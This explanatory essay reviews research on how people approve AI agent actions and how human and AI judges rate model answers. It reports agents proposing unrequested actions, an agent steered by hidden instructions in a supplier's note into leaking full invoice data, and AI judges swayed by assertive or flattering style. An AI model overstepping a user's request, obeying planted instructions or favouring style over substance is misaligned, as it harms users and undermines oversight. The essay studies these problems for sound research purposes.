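If Arad and Maltz are right, adding a Plan C with no risk of data loss could lead the manager to choose Plan B over Plan A, even if Plan C is too expensive to consider.

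## Do people overlook risk when they choose or approve AI plans?

The manager who chose between two ways of moving customer records was imaginary. The closest real study, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines what people want an AI agent to do after it has caused harm. (An agent here is an AI system that acts on a computer by itself, for example by editing files or sending messages.) It gives the example of an agent that installs a routine software update, which turns out to be malicious. The agent could cut the network connection and stop the malicious program, or it could wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change every password, which is more thorough but slower and more disruptive.

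The researchers had a language model write scenarios of this kind and recovery plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices in their own words, and the researchers identified eight attributes in the explanations. Another 230 people then judged 1,130 pairs. They scored each plan from 1 to 5 on every attribute, then said which one they would want the agent to carry out if the harm had happened to them.

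The table shows how much one extra point on an attribute changed the odds that people chose a plan, with the other scores held equal. The percentages and 95 percent intervals are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors Li and colleagues report.

| Attribute | Change in odds per point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +29% | +11% to +51% |
| Focus on the core problem | +28% | +10% to +50% |
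| Avoiding side harms | +9% | −9% to +32% |
| Communication with those affected | +9% | −5% to +25% |
| Respect for users' autonomy | +6% | −10% to +23% |
| Likelihood of success | −2% | −19% to +17% |
| Preventing a recurrence | −8% | −20% to +6% |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% | −41% to −11% |

Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness reliably predicted the choice, and comprehensiveness counted against a plan. Side harms, the new harms a plan might cause, did not, but their interval is wide enough to include the estimate for speed. The study therefore does not show that side harms mattered less than speed.

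The result for likelihood of success is another reason for caution, because people want plans that work. The scores probably overlapped, since someone who thinks a plan is well focused is also likely to think that it will work and do no further damage. Each attribute's estimate in the regression reflects only what the others do not explain. The wording may also have hidden some of the effect of side harms. The question was whether a plan caused any side harms, but a high score was supposed to mean that it avoided them. Anyone who misread the scale would have pulled the estimate toward zero.

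Speed was also partly a matter of safety in these scenarios, since the damage often continued until the agent stopped it. One participant chose the faster plan because the problem was serious and freezing the website immediately seemed best. Choosing speed for that reason is quite different from accepting a greater risk of data loss to save 10 hours of staff time.

Everyone saw the side harms, because they had to score them before choosing. The study therefore can't show what people would have missed without that prompt. If side harms did have little effect on choices, either other attributes outweighed them or the plans differed little in their side harms. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because each person judged only five pairs. The role of evaluability is hard to assess, because the researchers did not vary how easy the side harms were to judge.

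### Approving one action at a time

An agent's user more often faces a single request, such as permission to delete a file. This is close to separate evaluation, since the only alternative on the screen is to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied such requests with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond what the user had requested.

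One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). The table shows how often people approved the unrequested actions when asked.

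| Unrequested action | Approved every action themselves | AI model screened actions first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
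| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Including actions that ran or stopped automatically, the assistant carried out 40 percent of the unrequested actions in the first group, 46 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

The rules settled little in advance, because 81 percent of them told the assistant to ask, and people then mostly said yes. It is less clear why they did so more often than people who had written no rules. Those who objected most strongly to a kind of action could forbid it and never see the request. That would raise the approval rate among the remaining requests, but it can't explain the higher total, which counts forbidden actions as blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan's experiment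 can't confirm this, and all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

Some people also approved actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in several example cases. On 56 occasions, someone who had answered "never" to an action later received a request for it, and on 24 of those they approved it. This resembles a preference reversal, although people may have found the action more reasonable in context.

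The risk was visible in this experiment because each request described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. People evidently read the descriptions, since they approved a phone call far more readily than a public post. Many probably saw a small risk and thought the action was worth it. An unrequested action can be harmless or even welcome, as the insurance would be to some travelers. Also, no real bank accounts or messages were at stake.

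Fatigue is a poor explanation for the differences between the groups, because the people who answered the most requests allowed the fewest unrequested actions. But they averaged less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who answer requests all day.

### How software practitioners judge requests

People who answer permission requests all day seem to base their decisions on the kind of action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all of those 107 (98 percent) were more willing to approve an action that only reads information. Most were also more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82 percent) or its access had clear limits (81 percent). Most were less willing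 to let it delete files (69 percent) or do something that did not fit the task (67 percent). Over half said they would never give it sensitive data or full administrative control of the computer.

These refusals work like the cutoffs in elimination by aspects. They are easy to apply without comparing options, because an action either needs administrative control or it doesn't.

Practitioners also consider whether they could undo an action. One interviewee would ask why the agent was trying to delete something, preferred to do it personally, and kept backups in case of mistakes, which is a sensible way to reduce the risk.

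When people judge a request by its kind, they can mistake a risky request for a safe one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run an ordinary setup script. Approving it in effect authorizes whatever code the script contains, a risk the user doesn't see in the request.

Salerno and colleagues rely on self-reports, which may be too flattering. In the survey, 73 percent claimed to fully understand what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees admitted that they understood only partly or not at all. The 48 percent who said they read requests carefully may also have overstated their care.

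### Fatigue and trust

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to requests after answering many of them. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing and just test the result.

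Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure for the coding agent Claude Code, whose users approve 93 percent of its requests. That rate could reflect either fatigue or careful review. We can't tell which without knowing which requests should have been refused. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 70 and approve the other 93 percent. A bored reviewer who approved 93 percent at random would let about 65 of the harmful ones through.

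Better evidence comes from cases where people stopped reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request had contained too little information (some reports involved both). People who turn off approval requests do not see the individual risks, but they may have accepted risk in general, since they could otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. This looks more like a trade-off between safety and convenience than a failure to understand the risk.

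The format of the requests makes that trade-off worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that a request with no context leaves the user essentially guessing. People who learn nothing from reading the requests have little reason to keep reading them. Fatigue and poor evaluability may therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

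Trust is another explanation. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57 percent were more willing to approve requests from a tool or vendor they trusted, and 32 percent supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and they describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says. Such a developer could judge every risk in the plan correctly and still miss a risk that arises when the agent departs from the plan.

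A user can reasonably treat an agent's good record as evidence against common mistakes, but not against rare disasters. An agent that causes serious damage once in 2,000 tasks, on average, has a 95 percent chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without causing any. Its user will feel that experience has shown it to be safe, even though 100 good results are almost as likely from this agent as from one that never causes serious damage.

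People could approve too many AI plans because they are tired of reviewing requests, because they trust the agent, or because the size of a risk is hard to evaluate without something to compare it with. A high approval rate fits all three explanations. If fatigue is responsible, the approval rate should rise as people review more requests. If trust is responsible, it should rise as the agent's record improves. If evaluability is the problem, people should respond more to the size of a risk once they have a comparison.

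### Risks that people did not see

A November experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the last prediction. It studied requests that look harmless unless one knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

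Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
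| The same facts as the log, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people facts they had lacked. Someone who saw only a short description could not have known that the report contained the full invoice data, and so could not have seen the risk. People with the log had all the facts but had to connect them. The last display connected these facts by stating that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. People still had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

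Stating the consequence should have reduced unsafe approvals if people with the log failed mainly because they couldn't work it out. Unsafe approvals were about 8 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated, but the 95 percent interval runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher, so the statement may have made no difference. With 20 people per display, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Fatigue is unlikely to matter much over 12 requests, but people who know something is often wrong may be more alert than those who rarely meet an unsafe request.

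Even a clear result would not have fully tested evaluability. Each request either broke an instruction or didn't, and the displays varied how easily people could discover this. Nobody had to judge whether a given probability of harm was high. There seems to be no experiment in which people choose or approve AI plans with a stated risk and only some of the people know the usual risk of such plans. Hsee and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the sound quality of CD changers. Until someone does the same for AI plans, the case that people overlook the risks because they can't judge them rests on analogy.

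There is some evidence that people can fail to see risks when an agent chooses for them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people complete tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. They did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two.

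They often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without recognizing the manipulation. They reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, though the difference is small given how few people took part. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one admitted to not seeing the others. A shopper on the same page would have compared the products (joint evaluation), but the agent's choice led its supervisor to judge one product almost in isolation (separate evaluation).

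### Safety against price and performance

Discrete choice experiments could measure how much performance, speed or money people would give up for a safer AI system. Recent ones have only come close to doing so. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems for medicine, bank loans or education. Each system had four of 11 ethical principles, including privacy, fairness and "non-maleficence", which covers safety and the prevention of harm.

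Safety came fifth, after privacy, fairness, transparency and trust. With the least valued principle, solidarity, set to zero, safety had about 64 percent of the weight of privacy. It counted for roughly twice as much as average in medicine and less than half as much as average in bank loans, which suggests that people thought about what could go wrong in each setting. People also differed widely. For an estimated 8 percent, safety mattered about three times as much as any other principle, while 47 percent responded to hardly anything except responsibility.

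Carroll and colleagues suggest that the larger group trusts institutions to oversee AI. But the same pattern would appear if these people answered carelessly or saw little difference between short phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation". As in other cases of attribute non-attendance, we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Participants saw no price, speed or level of performance for the systems, so the ranking compares safety only with other virtues. They also learned only whether a system was designed to be safe, not how safe it was.

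Other experiments include money but test privacy instead of safety. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose between subscriptions that differed in price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained advertising. Price was the main reason for 38 percent of selections. The privacy terms were plain yes-or-no features, so people who chose a cheaper plan with worse terms probably decided the saving was worth it.

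*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) adds a probability of loss. Some participants could use an AI shopping assistant that might leak their data and so lose them money, while others faced the same chance of losing the same amount in a lottery. Comparing the two groups can show whether people mind a leak more than an equal financial loss, but not whether they can tell a high chance of a leak from a low one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets public safety against innovation, but as aims of regulation, and a voter who sincerely wants regulators to put safety first may still choose the faster assistant as a customer.

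## Do ratings and comparisons of AI outputs favour what is easy to judge?

Developers train AI systems on people's judgments, so people can influence what these systems do without ever approving an AI plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes this procedure and cites a review which found that most major papers on it don't report how much the people agreed with each other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that AI systems now often do the judging instead, both in training and in ranking finished models. If the people or AI systems judging the answers overlook an attribute, models trained on their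 judgments may learn to neglect it.

Judges either score one answer at a time or pick the better of two. These methods resemble separate and joint evaluation, respectively. An answer's truth seems hard to judge, while its length and tone are obvious. Evaluability therefore seems to imply that truth will count for more when judges see two answers. But scoring and picking are different tasks, so a difference between their results may not come from the number of answers shown.

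### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes from 0 to 100. On average, they gave helpfulness 90, factual accuracy 89, good writing 87, safety 81, covering several viewpoints 76, creativity 70 and reflecting their own values 54. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

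Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the 29,347 answers. Seven were meant to represent the attributes in the survey; for example, the number of cautionary phrases was meant to represent safety. The survey had not asked about the other five. The table shows how much the rating changed when an answer scored one standard deviation higher on a feature than the other answers to the same prompt, with the other features held equal.

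| Feature | Attribute it stands for | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.1 |

If people reward what they say they value, someone who gives safety an especially high priority should reward safe answers more than other people do. Using text measures, Chen and colleagues found this pattern for hardly any of the seven attributes, and the average effect was 0.09 points, which chance could easily produce. They then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, and the average effect rose to 0.93 points. For example, people who cared more about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The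 effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different attribute.

So people are not simply wrong about what they value. Poor measures explain much of the first result, since an answer can be safe without a single cautionary phrase, and counting numbers and proper names is a poor way to measure accuracy. Nobody checked whether the answers were true. Participants also rated the safety of the answers they chose at 85 out of 100 on average, so the answers may rarely have differed much in safety.

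The result for length is harder to dismiss. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts, but they may also have judged accuracy by length because they couldn't check it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but people's priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded it.

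### Factual errors and confident answers

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), did look for errors. One group of people rated answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less.

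Evaluability would predict this difference in weight between refusals and factual errors, because anyone can see that a model has refused, but finding a factual error takes work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.94 about refusals and 0.64 about factual errors. However, unreliable error marks would make factual errors look less influential even if people cared about them a great deal, because some marked errors would not be real and some real ones would be unmarked. A refusal may also be worse than one wrong date. Finally, the weights come from a linear model, and Kitch and Shah (2026) proved in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that such a model can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when people's real preferences are more complex and the data are unbalanced.

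Hosking and colleagues' second experiment avoids some of these problems. They used hidden instructions to make models answer more or less assertively, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The other annotators missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Here a confident tone changed how accurate the answer seemed, rather than just outweighing its accuracy.

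*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why accuracy has little influence on overall preferences. Trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, checking facts when necessary and spending an average of 12 minutes on each pair. They could call a tie on any criterion.

| Criterion | Ties |
|---|---|
| Safety | 95% |
| Truthfulness | 72% |
| Relevance | 43% |
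| Naturalness | 38% |
| Overall quality | 14% |

In at least 59 percent of pairs, then, the annotators preferred one answer overall but considered the two equally truthful. Someone who followed a lexicographic rule with truth first would also have to decide those pairs on another attribute. A reward model trained on the overall verdicts would learn mostly from pairs in which truth made no difference, even if every annotator put truth first. However, Mikhailov and colleagues excluded examples that needed extensive fact-checking, where errors would be hardest to find.

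### When scores and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. One group of people scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another group picked the better of two or called them equal. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks. They report that the two methods disagreed about 60 percent of the time, but this figure includes every case in which only one method produced a tie.

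| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 41% | 42% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

True reversals were therefore much rarer than the headline suggests. Some must be noise, because different people did the two tasks and people often disagreed even on the same task.

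It is also unclear which attributes matter more when people compare answers. The abstract describes a case in which people rated a denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. An example printed in full shows the opposite pattern. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring". People who scored the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7 for breaking the rules and the shorter one 4.

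Whether people score answers or compare them can change which AI system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from the same language model. They measured how often the selected answers beat those of a reference model. When people compared answers, selecting by scores raised the win rate from 34 to 39 percent, and selecting by comparisons raised it to 45 percent. When people scored answers one at a time, the two reward models did about equally well.

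A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), found a similar gap between judging parts and judging the whole. When judging comments on individual sentences, people agreed with the AI system's about as often as with the human's. When asked which set of comments they preferred overall, 44 percent chose the AI system's and 23 percent the human's. The researchers attribute this overall preference to style and structure.

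### AI systems as judges

Experimenters can test an AI judge on the same answers thousands of times, changing only the method. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ordinary pairs of answers and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people about which answer was better.

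| Judge | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, single scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparing answers helped the judges with ordinary pairs but hurt them with adversarial ones. Part of the benefit may come from the scoring scale, because the judges scored ordinary answers in whole numbers, which often produces ties, and scored adversarial answers more finely. The harm was smaller for better judges, falling from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may not be a serious problem for today's best models.

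Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, isolated the effect of style. They had a model rewrite the answer that another model, acting as judge, had ranked lower. The rewrite sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering but kept the same content. When the judge evaluated the answers again, its preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases if it compared them directly, but in only 9 percent if it scored each one separately. The four judges were open-weight models that are now well behind the best.

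Newer tests don't all favor single scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge. It could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices reflected real differences in quality that didn't show in the scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that single scores varied with the language of an answer, while accuracy in comparisons remained high, probably because both answers in a pair were in the same language and any bonus for the language cancelled out.

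By contrast, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small models as judges. When they scored answers individually, the scores for paired answers differed by less than half a point out of 10 on average. When they compared the two answers directly, they still named a winner, and often named a different one when asked again. A reward model trained on such verdicts would treat a near-tie as a clear preference.

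AI judges do not all favour the same superficial attributes. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models preferred answers padded with filler, one was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges picked the longer answer more often than people did. For overall quality, this gap was 9 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar.

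### AI agents that shop

AI systems also compare products for people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents based on 17 models look at two similar products in an online store and put one in the cart. The researchers varied the order of the products and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some. For comparison, thirty people chose between the same products.

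The table shows, for four of the agents, by how many percentage points each advantage raised the chance that the agent chose a product.

| Chooser | Higher customer rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Added message | Added message, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81 | 12 (not significant) | 56 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
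| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 (not significant) | 37 | 56 |
| People | 5 (not significant) | 9 (not significant) | Not tested | 10 | Not tested |

Most of these agents behaved somewhat as if they followed a lexicographic rule, comparing ratings first, then price if the ratings were equal, and anything else last. Larger differences in price or rating had little additional effect, as one would expect if the agents mainly noticed which product was cheaper or rated higher. They did not follow the rule strictly, since price and messages had some influence even when ratings differed. The tests with equal ratings also used different pairs of products, which may explain some of the change in the agents' choices.

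Agents readily changed their priorities when the researchers described the user. When told that the user had a tight budget, they chose mainly on price, and other attributes lost most of their influence. When told that the user distrusted experts, they gave expert recommendations almost no weight.

Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, but choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible for an agent that knows nothing else about what its user wants. Even "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a good reason to buy something. Order effects are clearer evidence of bias. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw that product first, and ratings and prices hardly affected its choice.

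Customer ratings are easy to judge, but Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that they often track objective quality poorly. An agent that relies on ratings may therefore miss differences in quality that take longer to find. In the experiments, the agents always had at least one other product to compare, so we can't tell whether they would have relied on ratings more or less if they had seen only one.

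### Why comparison can favor style

Students who compared two music dictionaries gave more weight to the number of entries, which was hard to judge from one dictionary alone. Why would comparing two answers make AI judges give more weight to tone?

One difference is that the number of entries was printed in the description, so the students needed the comparison only to tell whether it was high. Readers of an AI answer aren't told how many of its statements are false, and comparing it with another answer doesn't reveal this. If two answers give different dates for a battle, the reader learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. If they make the same mistake, or discuss different things, comparing them doesn't help the reader find errors.

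In the experiments on AI judges, the important attribute was often easy to judge alone. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing a second answer. It is harder to tell how assertive a single answer ought to be than to see which of two answers is more assertive. Evaluability would therefore predict that tone, even if it is superficial, gains influence when answers are compared.

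*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. When one AI judge scored speech recordings one at a time, it gave louder versions and the originals identical scores, but it preferred the louder versions in 59 percent of comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the originals' scores were already at the top of the scale, so the louder versions could not score higher.

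Tie-breaking accounts for some of the effect. When two answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave them identical single scores 85 to 93 percent of the time, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons, although the prompt allowed it. In the other comparisons, they often chose by style. The people choosing between Slovic's typists also had to break a tie, but they used the more important attribute. Tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation, because assertive answers also beat better ones. When the researchers made an answer that broke one or two of the three instructions sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while single scores stayed about as accurate as before.

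Difficulty in judging can't explain all the mistakes either. Jeong and colleagues asked AI judges to list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before deciding, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but picked it anyway, giving the flaw too little weight. Prominence would predict the opposite, since the prompt made following the instruction the most important attribute, and having to choose should have increased its weight. Judges did better when they assessed each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36 to 54 percent but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

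When comparing answers side by side, people may be less swayed than model judges by attributes that shouldn't matter. Li and Hsee found that people gave less weight to an attribute in joint evaluation if they thought it shouldn't affect their decision, and most people would agree that a confident tone shouldn't. Tripathi and colleagues' model judges favored elaborate answers even though the prompt told them to ignore length. But Hosking and colleagues always showed people two answers at a time, so they could not test whether a confident tone misleads people more or less when they see only one.

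## What makes a hard-to-judge attribute count?

Medical experts would call a hospital's 93 percent survival rate for pneumonia patients only fair, though it may sound good. They consider 95 to 98 percent good. Medical Xpress' *Picking quality health care* (2009) gives these figures in its account of research by the psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues, who tested whether people use a number more when they can see how experts would rate it.

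### Labels on quality figures

Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008), in *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, gave students, working-age adults and older people figures on the quality of imaginary hospitals and health plans. Half of the participants also saw labels showing how good or bad each figure was. With labels, 54 percent chose a higher-quality health plan, compared with 39 percent without them. Among older adults, the shares were 54 and 35 percent. According to Medical Xpress, people who saw labels gave more weight to quality and less to cost, and their passing moods had less effect on their judgments. The labels made the most difference to people who were less good with numbers.

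The labels came with lines that divided each scale into categories, so the lines may have helped by making the chart simpler. Peters (2020), in *Affect and Deliberation*, describes a test of this. People chose among six health plans, three with a premium of $50 a month and three with a premium of $100. One plan at each price counted as the best for quality, though it cost a dollar or two more per visit to the doctor. Of the people who saw only the figures, 35 percent chose one of these two plans, compared with 36 percent of those who also saw lines and 53 percent of those who saw both lines and labels. Random choice would give about 33 percent. Without labels, the quality figures seem to have had almost no effect on the result, although people may have been choosing carefully by cost.

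Labels can also persuade people to pay more. Hibbard and Peters (2003), in *Supporting Informed Consumer Health Care Decisions*, describe an experiment in which the best-performing health plan was also the most expensive. People chose it more often when they saw performance as one, two or three stars. Outside the laboratory, a public report on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin marked better and worse performance with plus and minus signs. People who had seen the report were more likely than others to say they would choose or recommend one of the top hospitals. This evidence is weaker because people who notice such a report may already care more about quality, and naming a preferred hospital is easier than traveling to it.

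*Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that an easy-to-judge display can quadruple the number of people who interpret comparative quality figures correctly, an even larger gain in understanding.

### The same attribute in other terms

People can learn from a label whether a value is good, but they may also need to know how the value relates to something they care about. Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* using the fuel economy of cars, which a seller can express in several ways. Here are two cars, each driven 15,000 miles a year with fuel at $3.50 a gallon.

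| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 25 miles per gallon | 30 miles per gallon |
| Yearly fuel cost | $2,100 | $1,750 |
| Yearly carbon dioxide | 5.3 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes |

The second and third rows add no new facts about the cars, since anyone who knows the mileage, the price of fuel and the carbon in a gallon could calculate them. But a buyer who worries about the climate may not think of it when she reads "25 miles per gallon". Ungemach and colleagues argue that an emissions figure reminds her of that concern and shows her which car serves it better. In three experiments, they found evidence that translations can act as such "signposts", making people with pro-environmental attitudes more likely to prefer the efficient car even when they could have worked out the new figures from what they already knew.

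The three rows in favor of Car B all give the same reason to buy it, but people may mistake them for three reasons. If people were only counting rows, though, the extra rows should sway everyone about equally, whatever they think of the environment. The link with people's attitudes suggests that translation does more than add to the count. It also limits translation, which will not make anyone care about emissions who didn't before.

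### Arranging options and attributes

People gave much more weight to the number of lives each charity saved when they could compare two charities side by side. The layout of a comparison also matters. In an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, a researcher reports that people were 15 percent more likely to choose a high-value health plan when its quality appeared next to its cost instead of above it. Summarizing the cost in one figure instead of five helped almost as much. People may take five cost figures as a sign that cost is important, as they might with three rows about fuel.

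The order of the options is harder to get right. Hibbard and Peters report that more people chose high-performing health plans when the plans at each price were listed in order of performance. In *Choosing a high-quality hospital*, Boyce, Dixon and colleagues tested a similar idea with an online experiment about where to have routine surgery. The experiment involved 1,200 UK citizens, according to LSE. People did worse with a list sorted by quality than with one sorted by distance, according to IESE Insight's *The role of information in choosing the right hospital*, although the researchers had expected the quality list to lead to better choices. The reason is not obvious, but the result suggests that designers should test a display before relying on it, even when it seems like common sense.

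### Stating priorities before choosing

If people neglect an attribute because they never think about how much it matters, one remedy is to ask them to consider its importance before they choose. In the hospital experiment, some people ranked the indicators by importance before they saw any hospitals. Fewer of them were very satisfied with their choice, and they did worst on a similar task a few weeks later, which everyone did without help. Researchers asked people in another group to reconsider if they had not picked the highest-quality hospital. This prompt could raise the share who picked that hospital, but the benefit did not necessarily last.

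However, ranking is a poor test of explicit trade-offs. A patient who ranks survival above distance has not said how many miles she would travel for one percentage point of survival, so she can't choose a hospital from her ranking alone. Persson's participants stated a trade-off by naming a fair price for the safer treatment, and most still decided by safety, though perhaps only to break the tie.

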